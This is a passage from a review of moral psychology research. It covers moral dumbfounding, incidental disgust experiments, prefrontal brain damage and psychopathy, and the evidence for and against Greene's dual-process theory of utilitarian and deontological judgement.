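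For the claim about affect, Haidt relies on his 1993 study with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias. They asked Americans and Brazilians about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. People's answers about how much watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about whether it did harm. But this correlation doesn't show that the discomfort produced the verdicts. When Turiel's group found that people who thought abortion wrong tended to believe that life begins at conception, Haidt replied that the verdict might have produced the belief. By the same reasoning, the verdict that it is wrong to eat the dog might have produced the discomfort.

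### Moral dumbfounding

The best-known evidence for the model comes from people's responses to a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say at once that it was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or mention emotional harm, although the story says there was none. Many end up saying they can't explain why but just know it is wrong. Haidt and his co-workers called this moral dumbfounding, in which someone stubbornly maintains a moral judgement, with some puzzlement, despite having no reasons to support it.

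Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) described the original experiment in *Moral dumbfounding*, a departmental report from Lund University. They interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia, and the interviewer challenged each reason a student gave. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes five tasks. The students judged the incest story, a case of cannibalism and the dilemma of Heinz, who could save his dying wife by stealing a drug. They also decided whether to drink juice that had had a sterilised cockroach in it, and whether to sign an agreement giving the experimenter their soul after death. The researchers expected students to reason normally about Heinz but to be left without reasons on the other tasks. At the start, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did in the incest story was OK, and by the end 32% did. The rest still disapproved, although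 the interviewer had rejected their arguments.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had good reasons but had stopped mentioning them. They first asked 24 American students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep the secret scored 83 on average, but the claim that their relationship would not suffer scored only 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences scored 20. People who don't believe an act was harmless have an obvious reason to condemn it.

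In a second study, Royzman and his colleagues interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of the 21 changed their verdict, and 15 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By the original standard, these students were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said they could not believe that the siblings or those close to them would escape bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all admitted they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

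The third study looked for people who disapproved but had no reasons left for doing so. Only 14 of the 53 students believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had disapproved. When the researchers questioned them, one changed her verdict, one changed her mind about harmless violations, and one explained that he had been reporting society's view, not his own. That left one of the 53 students dumbfounded. Disgust at the story correlated with disapproval, but no longer predicted it significantly once the analysis controlled for whether students believed that the relationship would survive.

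The psychologist Cillian McHugh and his co-workers think this filter removes too many people. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated the interviews with four stories, and participants admitted having no reason in 17% of cases. In a later paper, *Reasons or Rationalisations*, they argued that agreeing with a reason does not show that one judged because of it. Suppose a man decides not to go swimming because it is too much effort. When his friend remarks that the beach will be crowded anyway, he says "exactly", although the crowd was not why he stayed at home. Similarly, students may have accepted the idea of harm only when a questionnaire offered it to them.

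They therefore excluded only people who had both endorsed a principle and mentioned it in their own words. In their first study, with 110 people, nobody who passed Royzman's filter was dumbfounded, but 8 of the 52 who passed the revised one were. Royzman's filter also excluded 12 of the 22 people who said that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, on the grounds that they had a reason to condemn them. In the largest study, with 502 people, 88 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", and 69 of them, about 14% of the whole sample, remained after the filtering.

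For that last figure, the researchers also required people to apply the harm principle consistently, for instance by condemning boxing and rugby. This was probably too strict, because someone can reasonably accept the risk of a broken nose but not the risk to a relationship with a sibling. The true rate is uncertain, but it is clearly well below the two-thirds that the original experiment seemed to show, and most people who condemn the siblings can give a reason.

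Dumbfounding, where it occurs, probably also has little to do with emotion. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave four stories to each of three samples, one from China, one from India and one mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. In each sample, some people were dumbfounded by the Heinz and footbridge stories, which were supposed to make people reason. Among the 181 Indian participants, 26% were dumbfounded by the footbridge story and 18% by the incest story. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people can learn to class an act as wrong without discussing why, and are then at a loss when someone asks. Bucciarelli and colleagues remark that many people would be just as stuck if asked why they shouldn't eat peas with a knife. Dumbfounding shows that people lack access to the grounds of some verdicts, which could be a feeling, a forgotten lesson or an unconscious inference.

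### Disgust from irrelevant sources

A more direct way to test whether emotion affects verdicts is to induce an emotion unrelated to the case. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (2005), Thalia Wheatley and Haidt used hypnosis to suggest to people that they would feel a pang of disgust when they read a particular ordinary word. One story containing the word was about a student who chose topics for campus discussions, and some participants judged even him to be doing something wrong. This is one of the few results in which emotion alone seems to have produced a verdict, although the average rating stayed close to the "not wrong at all" end of the scale.

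*Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, 2008) reports four experiments that induced disgust with a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk, the memory of a disgusting experience or a film clip of a revolting toilet. Disgusted people judged various acts more harshly. But in the three experiments that measured how attentive people usually are to their bodily sensations, the effect appeared only in those who were highly attentive. Sadness did not have the same effect.

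Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin collected all the experiments of this kind they could find, including unpublished ones, for *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). Across 50 studies, the average effect was d = 0.11, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. With an effect of that size, about 54% of disgusted people would judge more harshly than the average person in the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if disgust made no difference. This estimate is probably too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this publication bias, the estimate fell to −0.01.

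These corrections rely on guesses about unpublished studies. Schnall and her co-authors also replied that the average hides a real effect on people who are attentive to their bodies. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (Johnson et al., 2016) tested this by repeating the recall experiment with more than a thousand students, and found no effect of disgust, whether or not the students were attentive to their bodies.

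Landy and Goodwin had found the largest effects for tastes and smells. In an experiment on taste by Kendall Eskine and his co-workers, 57 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral, and those who had the bitter drink gave harsher verdicts. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) later repeated this experiment in multiple laboratories in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, combining results from eleven samples with 1,137 people in total. The differences were much smaller than in the original, some went in the opposite direction, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

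So there is now little reason to think that a bad smell or taste makes people judge noticeably more harshly, let alone condemn what they would otherwise accept. The experiments provide less evidence about emotions directed at the act itself, such as the anger the woman in the meeting felt at what her colleague did. People may be good at setting aside a feeling when they can tell that it comes from a dirty desk, and still rely on one that seems to come from the case they are judging. It is hard to change how people feel about an act without also changing what they believe about it, so no experiment of this design can settle whether such feelings affect their verdicts.

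### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Researchers also study this question in people with brain injuries. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low in the front of the brain, above the eyes. Adults with damage there usually keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules, but show less empathy, guilt and embarrassment, and weaker bodily reactions to disturbing pictures.

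Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements*, compared six such patients with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve with no brain damage. The patients gave normal answers to dilemmas that involved no direct physical harm and to eight cases of direct harm that are easy to judge, such as pushing a hated boss off a building. The groups differed only on thirteen hard cases that set direct harm against a greater benefit, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers will not find and kill everyone in hiding. In those cases the patients approved of the harm more often than either comparison group.

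In *Selective Deficit in Personal Moral Judgment Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007) obtained a similar result with seven patients and twelve healthy people. The patients were more willing to approve of direct personal harm, and quicker to do so, but they answered like the healthy participants when the harm was impersonal.

This is better evidence than the disgust experiments that emotion helps cause some verdicts, because the patients had lost emotions that people would normally feel about the act. But that role may be limited. If verdicts in general depended on those emotions, we would expect the patients not to object to killing the boss, but they did. Thirteen patients are not many, but two separate laboratories found much the same pattern.

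It is less clear what the patients had lost. In *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage* (2007), Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had patients play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, which looks like more anger rather than less. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) found that nine patients judged failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, more leniently than other people did. The patients knew what the attacker intended but gave it less weight. The region may therefore help people use several kinds of information in a judgement, of which emotional reactions are only one.

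All these patients had grown up with intact brains. In *Arrested Development*, Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) studied people whose damage to the same region occurred in childhood or adolescence. When judging simple stories, this group was more likely than others to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting people for personal gain. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such acts, as healthy people do. The contrast suggests that emotional reactions, or something else that depends on this region, matter more for acquiring moral standards than for applying them later. The early cases fit better than the adult ones with the claim that moral concepts require emotion, though even the patients with early damage had some moral concepts.

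### Psychopathy and moral knowledge

People with psychopathy are a larger group, and their moral emotions have typically been weak since childhood. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, little guilt or empathy, manipulativeness and impulsive behaviour. Clinicians usually measure it with a checklist scored from an interview and the person's records. If moral concepts require emotion, people with high scores should have trouble telling what is morally wrong, even if they can recite the rules.

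James Blair reported such trouble in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995). He theorized that healthy children come to see hurting others as wrong because they find other people's distress aversive, and that psychopaths lack this reaction. He gave Turiel's questions about moral and conventional rules to ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of British high-security hospitals. The psychopaths did not make the usual distinction, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong.

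The psychopaths in Blair's study treated breaches of convention as wrong even when the authorities allowed them. Blair had predicted the opposite error, that they would treat hitting someone as merely breaking a rule. He suggested that they condemned everything because they hoped to be released and wanted to seem reformed. If so, their answers are weak evidence of whether they could tell moral rules from conventional ones. The philosopher Shaun Nichols also objected that an earthquake victim's distress is aversive although nobody has done anything wrong. Ayars makes a similar objection to stored values.

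In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them how many of these other people had rated as wrong even without a rule against them. The prisoners had to pick out those acts, so they had no incentive to condemn everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did.

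Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) used sacrificial dilemmas instead. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders in the Netherlands with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people, and found that all three groups judged direct personal harm less permissible than impersonal harm, to about the same degree. The paper's title, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, goes further than this result. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the footbridge case has no agreed answer, so judgements about it can't show that someone knows right from wrong.

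In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) combined the available studies of psychopathy and moral judgement. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to moral dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Both correlations differ reliably from zero, but psychopathy scores account for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers to the dilemmas. People with psychopathy, which is defined by weak moral emotion, therefore give moral answers much like everyone else's.

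Some philosophers would reply that these people only know what others call wrong, much as someone who is colour-blind can learn that ripe tomatoes are called red. Jesse Prinz holds that judging an act to be bad *is* recognising one's own aversive response to it. Aharoni and his co-workers can't rule out this objection, because they asked prisoners to match other people's ratings. But the objection makes the theory hard to test. If a psychopath who sorts new cases correctly, gives suitable reasons and says that murder is wrong still doesn't count as judging it wrong, it is unclear what result would count against Prinz. Psychopaths also have some emotions, so a strict test would need people who have none, and probably no such people exist.

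### Parallel systems and May's rationalism

Marc Hauser, one of Cima's co-authors, proposed the reverse of Haidt's order. In his theory, an innate "moral grammar" first produces an unconscious verdict, and emotion follows from it. Bucciarelli and colleagues hold instead that emotion and moral evaluation come from independent systems that run in parallel, and that either may finish first and influence the other. Their Turin experiments tested this idea and found no uniform order.

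However, the lack of a uniform order does not show that the systems are independent. The students who reported which reaction came first also rated the strength of both, and the two ratings correlated at about 0.9. Much of that correlation must come from mixing good deeds with bad ones, but it would also be expected if both reactions drew on a shared understanding of what had happened.

Bucciarelli and her co-workers make a stronger argument, based on the content of verdicts. Piaget told children about a boy who steals a roll for a hungry friend and a girl who steals a ribbon for herself. One six-year-old thought the boy should get the worse punishment because rolls cost more. A nine-year-old thought the girl was naughtier because she took the ribbon for herself. If emotion alone produced these verdicts, it would have to respond to prices in one child and to motives in the other. An emotional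 system that could do this would be making inferences, and the contrast between emotion and reasoning would largely disappear.

In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May argues that moral verdicts come from inference, much of it fast and unconscious, about matters such as consequences, intentions and whether someone actively caused the harm. Emotion can help by directing attention or prompting further thought, but he finds no good evidence that it produces verdicts independently of such inference. He reads the disgust experiments as showing, at most, that disgust makes people rate acts slightly more harshly, without changing whether they judge them wrong. He notes that psychopaths also tend to have trouble with attention, planning and learning from punishment, so any defect in their moral judgement may come from poor reasoning rather than missing emotion.

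May has a strong case against the idea that raw feeling decides what people condemn, but it is less clear that this case counts against Haidt. Haidt also thinks that intuition is a kind of cognition, and mainly denies that *conscious* reasoning produces most verdicts. May counts unconscious inference as reasoning, so the two can agree on how someone reached a quick verdict and disagree only about whether to call the process reasoning. They do disagree about affect, which Haidt considers part of every moral intuition and May considers dispensable. On this point, the study by Koenigs and colleagues supports May in its easy dilemmas and Haidt in its hard ones.

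The patients injured early in life are harder for a rationalist account to explain, because they seem never to have fully acquired standards that patients with the same injury later in life keep. A rationalist can answer that the damage also disrupts learning from consequences, and that a child who doesn't learn from consequences will reason badly about other people's interests. Since the injury impairs both emotion and learning, their cases cannot establish which of the two a child needs to develop a normal moral sense.

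## The dual-process theory and the evidence for and against it

The patients whom Koenigs and colleagues studied disagreed with other people only about cases that set direct harm against a greater benefit. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory offers an explanation. It holds that when most people imagine pushing a man off a footbridge, they have an automatic emotional response against it. To approve of the push, they must override that response with controlled reasoning, which compares one death with five. The thought of throwing a switch triggers little or no such response, so people usually decide by comparing the deaths. If brain damage weakens the emotional response, people should approve of the push more often, as the patients did.

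Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, separates the theory into claims that could be true or false independently. One is that automatic processes, which are quick, effortless and unconscious, produce deontological judgements. Another is that controlled processes, which are slower, effortful and conscious, produce utilitarian ones. Greene also holds that deontological judgements come from emotion and utilitarian ones from cognition, but this is a separate claim, because a process can be automatic without being emotional. An experiment that hurries people therefore tests the claim about automatic processes but provides little evidence about emotion.

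Greene intends the theory to cover moral judgement in general, but nearly all the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas. Utilitarianism also conflicts with common opinion about whether parents may favour their own children, whether criminals deserve to suffer, and how much people should give to distant strangers. Kahane mentions a 2012 study outside the usual dilemmas, co-written by Greene, whose result is awkward for the theory. Most people found it more intuitive to cooperate than to act selfishly, which looks like an intuition in favour of the common good.

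### The brain-imaging studies

*An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001) reports Greene and his co-workers' first test of the role of emotion. They scanned people judging "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge, and "impersonal" ones, such as the switch. In a personal dilemma, the agent would seriously injure a particular person, and not merely by deflecting an existing threat. As the researchers had predicted, personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions then associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in regions associated with working memory.

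The researchers also timed the answers and found that people took longest when they approved of the harm in a personal dilemma. Greene compared this to the Stroop task, in which people see the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the ink. They are slow because they must suppress the urge to read the word.

This result did not hold up when McGuire and his co-workers reanalysed the data in 2009. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes how they traced the pattern to a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the harm. Without those dilemmas, people were slower to judge personal cases than impersonal ones, whichever answer they gave. Greene accepted the correction. Rare answers tend to be slow whatever their content, and *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) cites work by Jonathan Baron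 that found no difference in speed when people were equally likely to give either answer.

The 2001 study compared two kinds of dilemma, so its scans could not show that different brain processes lead to different answers. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004) addressed this by comparing people's answers to difficult personal dilemmas, such as the one about the crying baby. Approval of the proposed action went with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in abstract reasoning and self-control. Difficult dilemmas also produced more activity than easy ones in the anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers think detects conflict between possible responses. The researchers concluded that emotion and reasoning sometimes compete.

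That conclusion depends on reverse inference, in which a researcher infers a mental process from activity in a brain region. The inference is weaker when the region is less specialised, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex takes part in many kinds of decision and in working memory generally. Activity in the supposedly emotional network from the 2001 study may reflect how much detail people are holding in mind, whatever the emotional tone. In the 2004 study itself, activity in one region associated with emotion accompanied *utilitarian* answers. Greene and his co-workers replied that linking utilitarian judgement with cognition alone would be too simple, which fits Cushman's point that reasoning about outcomes also involves affect. But if emotional activity is compatible with either answer, finding it in a scan does little to support the theory.

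### Distracting and hurrying people

A more direct test is to make deliberation harder and see whether people's answers change. In 2008 Greene and his co-workers asked 82 people to read dilemmas on a screen while digits scrolled past beneath the text. Some of the time, participants also had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. Psychologists call this kind of distraction cognitive load. If only utilitarian answers depend on deliberation, load should make them slower or rarer and leave deontological answers unaffected.

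Cognitive load slowed utilitarian answers by about 0.75 seconds on average and did not slow deontological ones, but people gave just as many utilitarian answers as without it. These results are compatible, because a distraction can delay a line of thought without stopping it. The delay fits Greene's theory, but it is weaker evidence than a change of answers would have been. It would also appear if the people who approved of the harm felt more torn about it and so had more to think through.

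In 2014, Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon asked people to memorise a pattern of dots while judging whether to kill one person to save either 5 or 500. Memorising a complicated pattern reduced approval when the killing would save 5 people but not when it would save 500. This appears to support Greene's theory, with the qualification that a large enough benefit needs no deliberation. Bertram Gawronski and Jennifer Beer interpreted the same results differently, noting that the number of lives at stake affected judgements only when the pattern was hard. If people needed spare mental capacity to take consequences into account, the number should have mattered less under heavy load.

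Studies of time pressure have also produced conflicting results. In two experiments with 67 and 80 people, Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig found that those who answered quickly were more likely to reject harm in difficult personal dilemmas. Tinghög and colleagues ran two much larger experiments, with over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Everyone judged four dilemmas, including the switch and the footbridge. In one experiment they hurried some people and made others wait, and in the other they gave some people a distracting task. Neither the timing nor the distraction changed how many people approved of the harm.

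### Measuring the two tendencies separately

All these experiments count rejecting the harm as both more deontological and less utilitarian. But a person who rejects the push might care a lot about not harming the man, or might care very little about the five workmen. In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski separated these possibilities with a method called process dissociation, which pairs each standard dilemma with a version in which the harm does not maximise welfare. In the footbridge case, for example, the trolley might be heading for an empty handcart instead of the five workmen.

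Let *c* be the proportion of cases in which a person rejects harm that does not maximise welfare, and *i* the proportion in which they reject harm that does. The model assumes that consequences decide the person's answer with probability U. They then reject the harm in the first kind of case and accept it in the second. When consequences do not decide the answer, the person rejects the harm with probability D, simply because it is harm, and otherwise accepts it. This gives two equations:

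c = U + (1 − U)D

i = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U = c − i, and rearranging the second gives D = i/(1 − U).

Suppose one person rejects 80% of the harms that don't maximise welfare and 50% of those that do. Then U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and D = 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. If a second person rejects 55% and 50% respectively, their U is 0.05 and their D is 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. A standard experiment measures only *i*, which is 0.50 for both people, so it would give them the same score even though the first responds much more to consequences.

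With separate scores, Greene's theory predicts more specifically that cognitive load should lower U and leave D unchanged. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes an experiment in which memorising a string of digits lowered U. Later results have been less clear. Across 12 studies with 2,577 people in total, encouraging deliberation or leaving it unhindered raised U by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.23, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

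Process dissociation still combines two reasons for rejecting harm. In its dilemmas, the harm always requires the person to do something, so anyone who dislikes intervening will get a high D score even if they have no particular objection to harm. The CNI model, which Gawronski and his co-workers introduced in 2017, separates these reasons by adding cases in which a moral norm requires action. For example, a lifeguard ought to rescue a drowning swimmer, but might need a boat that is about to take medicine to five dying people. The model estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I) from four kinds of case:

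| What decides the answer | Norm forbids acting, but acting does more good | Norm forbids acting, and acting does less good | Norm requires acting, and acting does more good | Norm requires acting, but acting does less good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Act | Refrain | Act | Refrain |
| Norms | Refrain | Refrain | Act | Act |
| Preference for inaction | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |

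The footbridge dilemma belongs in the first column. The probability that a person refuses to push is (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I. If C is 0.2, N is 0.25 and I is 0.5, which are invented values, the first term is 0.20 and the second is 0.30, so the person refuses half the time. But 60% of those refusals come from a preference for doing nothing, which has little to do with duties or rights, so it would be a mistake to call them all deontological.

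### What the combined studies show

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results, so researchers have pooled their results. The largest analysis so far, *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers 731 effects from 139 studies. It found that conditions favouring intuition made deontological answers slightly more likely (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26).

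The odds here are the number of deontological answers divided by the number of utilitarian ones. If half of people reject the harm when they deliberate, the odds are 1. Relying on intuition raises the odds to 1.18, so 54% (1.18/2.18) reject the harm. This is an increase of 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 6. The increase is smaller if most people give the same answer when they deliberate. If 80% reject the harm when they deliberate, about 82.5% do when they rely on intuition.

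A 2024 meta-analysis of 44 papers with 14,003 participants found no significant effect. The average was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene's theory predicts, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. Multiplying a difference in standard deviations by about 1.81 gives the approximate logarithm of the odds ratio, so 0.06 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.1, or nearly 3 percentage points, and the top of the interval corresponds to about 1.24. The 2025 estimate of 1.18 is close to the 2024 average and within its confidence interval, so the two results are compatible.

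The larger analysis could measure a small effect more precisely, which may be the main reason only its result was statistically significant. The two analyses may also have included different kinds of study. The 2024 analysis kept only experiments that asked what was right, acceptable or permissible, and left out those that asked people what they would do or which outcome they preferred. Even an experiment as large as Tinghög and colleagues' could miss an effect of this size, because with 700 people in each group, the margin of error for a single dilemma would be about 5 percentage points.

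The true effect may be smaller still. In the 2024 analysis, small studies that contradicted the theory were rarer than expected, which suggests publication bias. One standard correction for this bias reduced the average effect to −0.02. Another, which tends to overcorrect, gave −0.11. The effect was also no larger in personal dilemmas, where the theory predicts the strongest effect. Studies that used only personal dilemmas averaged 0.03.

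Even at 4 points, the effect of hindering deliberation is much smaller than the 30-point difference between the footbridge and the switch in the survey by Awad and colleagues. Spotting digits or answering quickly might not prevent people from deliberating, especially when the calculation is as easy as comparing five with one. If so, these experiments never tested the theory properly and can't support it either, though for years they were among its main evidence.

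### Reflective people and permissive people

Comparisons between people support the theory more consistently. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, or who do well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, tend to give more utilitarian answers. But Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, point out that most of these studies asked only whether the harm was permissible, whereas a strict utilitarian thinks that saving the greater number is *required*. When Royzman and his co-workers let people choose between "permissible but optional" and "required" in 2015, those who did well on the puzzles were no more likely to call the sacrifice required, though they were somewhat more likely to call it permissible but optional.

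Gouiran and Cova suspected that reflective people are more lenient in general. They wrote short stories about minor wrongs that had no justification, and gave these and some sacrificial dilemmas to two groups of more than 400 people. Reflective people judged the minor wrongs less harshly, and this leniency statistically accounted for at least part of the link between reflection and utilitarian answers. This kind of analysis can't prove causation, but it suggests that some people who approve of the push may do so because they are slower to condemn anyone, not because they have concluded that saving more lives justifies it.

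Others may approve because the harm bothers them less. Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Cold or calculating?*, gave 16 people sacrificial dilemmas and two personality questionnaires. One measured how much they enjoyed thinking, and the other "psychoticism", a trait that includes low empathy and disregard for social norms. Both scores correlated with utilitarian answers, at 0.51 and 0.58, but hardly at all with each other. People who enjoyed thinking also tended to find the utilitarian choices harder, whereas people who scored high on psychoticism did not. With so few participants, the true correlations could be very weak or very strong. But if people can reach the same answer in either way, researchers cannot tell from the answer alone whether someone reasoned more or was less bothered by the harm.

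### Kahane's alternative

Kahane's main objection is that Greene's experiments confuse whether an answer is utilitarian with whether it is counterintuitive. In the footbridge case, most people find the utilitarian answer counterintuitive, so any extra effort behind it might come from going against an intuition, whatever the intuition recommends. To separate the two, experiments need to include cases in which the *deontological* answer is counterintuitive, such as refusing to tell a lie that would prevent serious harm.

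In a 2012 brain-imaging study, Kahane and his co-workers compared dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is counterintuitive with dilemmas in which it is intuitive. They first asked 18 people for their unreflective opinions and classed an answer as intuitive if a clear majority gave it. Other people then judged both kinds of dilemma in a scanner. Approving of the push is utilitarian and refusing to tell the helpful lie is not, but both answers are counterintuitive, and people showed very similar patterns of brain activity when they gave either one. Kahane concludes that controlled processing goes with counterintuitive answers in general and has no special connection with utilitarian ones.

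Kahane's own results only partly support that conclusion. People rated counterintuitive judgements as more difficult, but they did not take longer over them or show more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They did show more activity in a part of the anterior cingulate associated with emotional conflict and guilt. The study therefore counts against Greene's pairing of reasoning with utilitarian answers more clearly than it supports Kahane's pairing of reasoning with counterintuitive ones. It also faces the problem of reverse inference, since similar brain activity does not guarantee similar thinking.

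Kahane also argues that the controlled processing consists of weighing one duty against another, and he rejects three other explanations. People could hardly be working out that they should maximise welfare, because someone who reached that conclusion would not need to reach it again for every dilemma. The processing could not be the arithmetic either, since people who reject the push also know that five is more than one. And if people were suppressing a feeling they regard as irrelevant, they should call the push required, but most of those who approve call it only permissible.

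Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage approve of direct harm quickly, which provides some support for the view that comparing costs and benefits need not be slow. In many of these patients, the damage extends to the prefrontal area that the 2004 study had linked to utilitarian answers. If the comparison were slow and depended on that area, they should have trouble with it. Greene replied that the damaged area helps people overcome an emotional response, which these patients no longer have, and that the area responsible for the reasoning is intact. Kahane proposes testing the patients under cognitive load. If load disrupts the weighing of duties, and these patients feel no conflict between duties, then load should not affect their utilitarian answers the way it affects other people's.

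In response to Kahane's general objection, Greene told him privately that the theory is really about intuitive and counterintuitive judgements. Kahane answers that the theory is then close to a truism. Most people would expect rejecting a strong intuition to take some effort, and we learn nothing about utilitarianism in particular from this.

### Two intuitions, and Greene's revision

Wim De Neys and his co-workers doubt that the utilitarian answer takes effort. In 2017 he and Michał Białek reported that people who reject the harm are intuitively sensitive to the lives it would save. If so, they have not simply overlooked that benefit. In 2019 Bence Bago and De Neys tested whether people start with a deontological answer and then correct it. They asked for two answers to each dilemma, the first as fast as possible and the second after reflection.

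People gave the utilitarian answer both times in about 74% of cases. In about 11% they switched from a deontological answer to a utilitarian one, as the theory would predict, and in about 10% they gave the deontological answer both times. So nearly nine in ten final utilitarian answers were the same as the person's first answer. However, about 85% of final answers were utilitarian, far more than researchers usually get for the footbridge dilemma. Many of the dilemmas probably had an easy utilitarian answer, and corrections might be more common in harder ones.

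In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) extended the criticism to theories that divide human thinking in general into a fast and a slow process. Greene replied the same year. He accepted that neither moral answer is reliably faster, that both come to mind quickly, and that choosing between them takes further processing. But he still held that the two responses come from different systems, one more emotional and the other more rational. In this version, the deontological response depends on a feeling attached to the act, which roughly corresponds to Cushman's stored values. The utilitarian response depends on an explicit understanding of the act's consequences, which roughly corresponds to Cushman's outcome-based values.

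Greene's main evidence for separate systems is that damage to different brain areas has opposite effects on patients' moral judgements. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes utilitarian answers more common, while damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining events, seems to make them rarer. In a 2016 study by Cornelia McCormick and her colleagues, patients with hippocampal damage gave many more deontological answers than other people. Their own reports and their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, suggested that emotion drove those answers. A second laboratory found something similar, but another group's results did not agree. In 2022 Jack van Honk and his colleagues also found more deontological answers in people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, which helps animals and people choose actions by their expected results.

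This is better evidence for two systems than the scans were, because it shows what happens when part of the brain stops working. If someone cannot easily imagine the five workmen being saved, their horror at the push might well determine their answer. Most of the evidence from cognitive load and time pressure also doesn't count against the revised theory, since it no longer predicts that hurried people will give more deontological answers. But that prediction made the original theory so easy to test. The revised theory is also closer to Kahane's picture of people weighing opposing considerations, because it holds that both answers arrive quickly and some further process decides between them.

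Some evidence also counts against the claim about emotion. Kahane reports that he and his co-workers found more deontological answers among people given a drug that reduces the bodily arousal in emotion. A simple version of Greene's theory would have predicted fewer, though bodily arousal may not be the part of emotion that matters.

Kahane's question about intuitive and counterintuitive answers applies to the patients too, because the studies used sacrificial dilemmas. Researchers could ask patients with hippocampal damage whether to tell a lie that would save someone's life. If these patients have trouble using outcomes in their judgements, they should reject the lie more often than other people do. If they only have trouble going against a strong intuition, they should approve of the lie as often as anyone else, since lying is the intuitive answer here.

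### Does the scoring assume the theory?

Quinlan and Cohen make the more basic objection that researchers who label one answer utilitarian and the other deontological have already assumed much of what they set out to test. The labels are accurate only if people use no other kind of moral reasoning, each kind always favours the answer named after it, and nobody makes a mistake in applying it. If half of a group approves of throwing the switch, perhaps half reasoned about consequences and half about duties. But they might all have been guessing, or some might have asked what a good person would do.

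The more elaborate scoring methods do not solve this problem. Process dissociation makes no allowance for error, because it treats every departure from the utilitarian pattern as a sign that consequences did not decide the answer. Suppose someone cares only about consequences but gives the wrong answer by mistake 10% of the time. They would reject 90% of the harms that don't maximise welfare and 10% of those that do. U is then 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and D is 0.10/0.20 = 0.50. This value of D would suggest a fairly strong objection to harm as such, although the person has none. The CNI model can go wrong in a similar way, because it too has no separate term for mistakes about consequences or norms.

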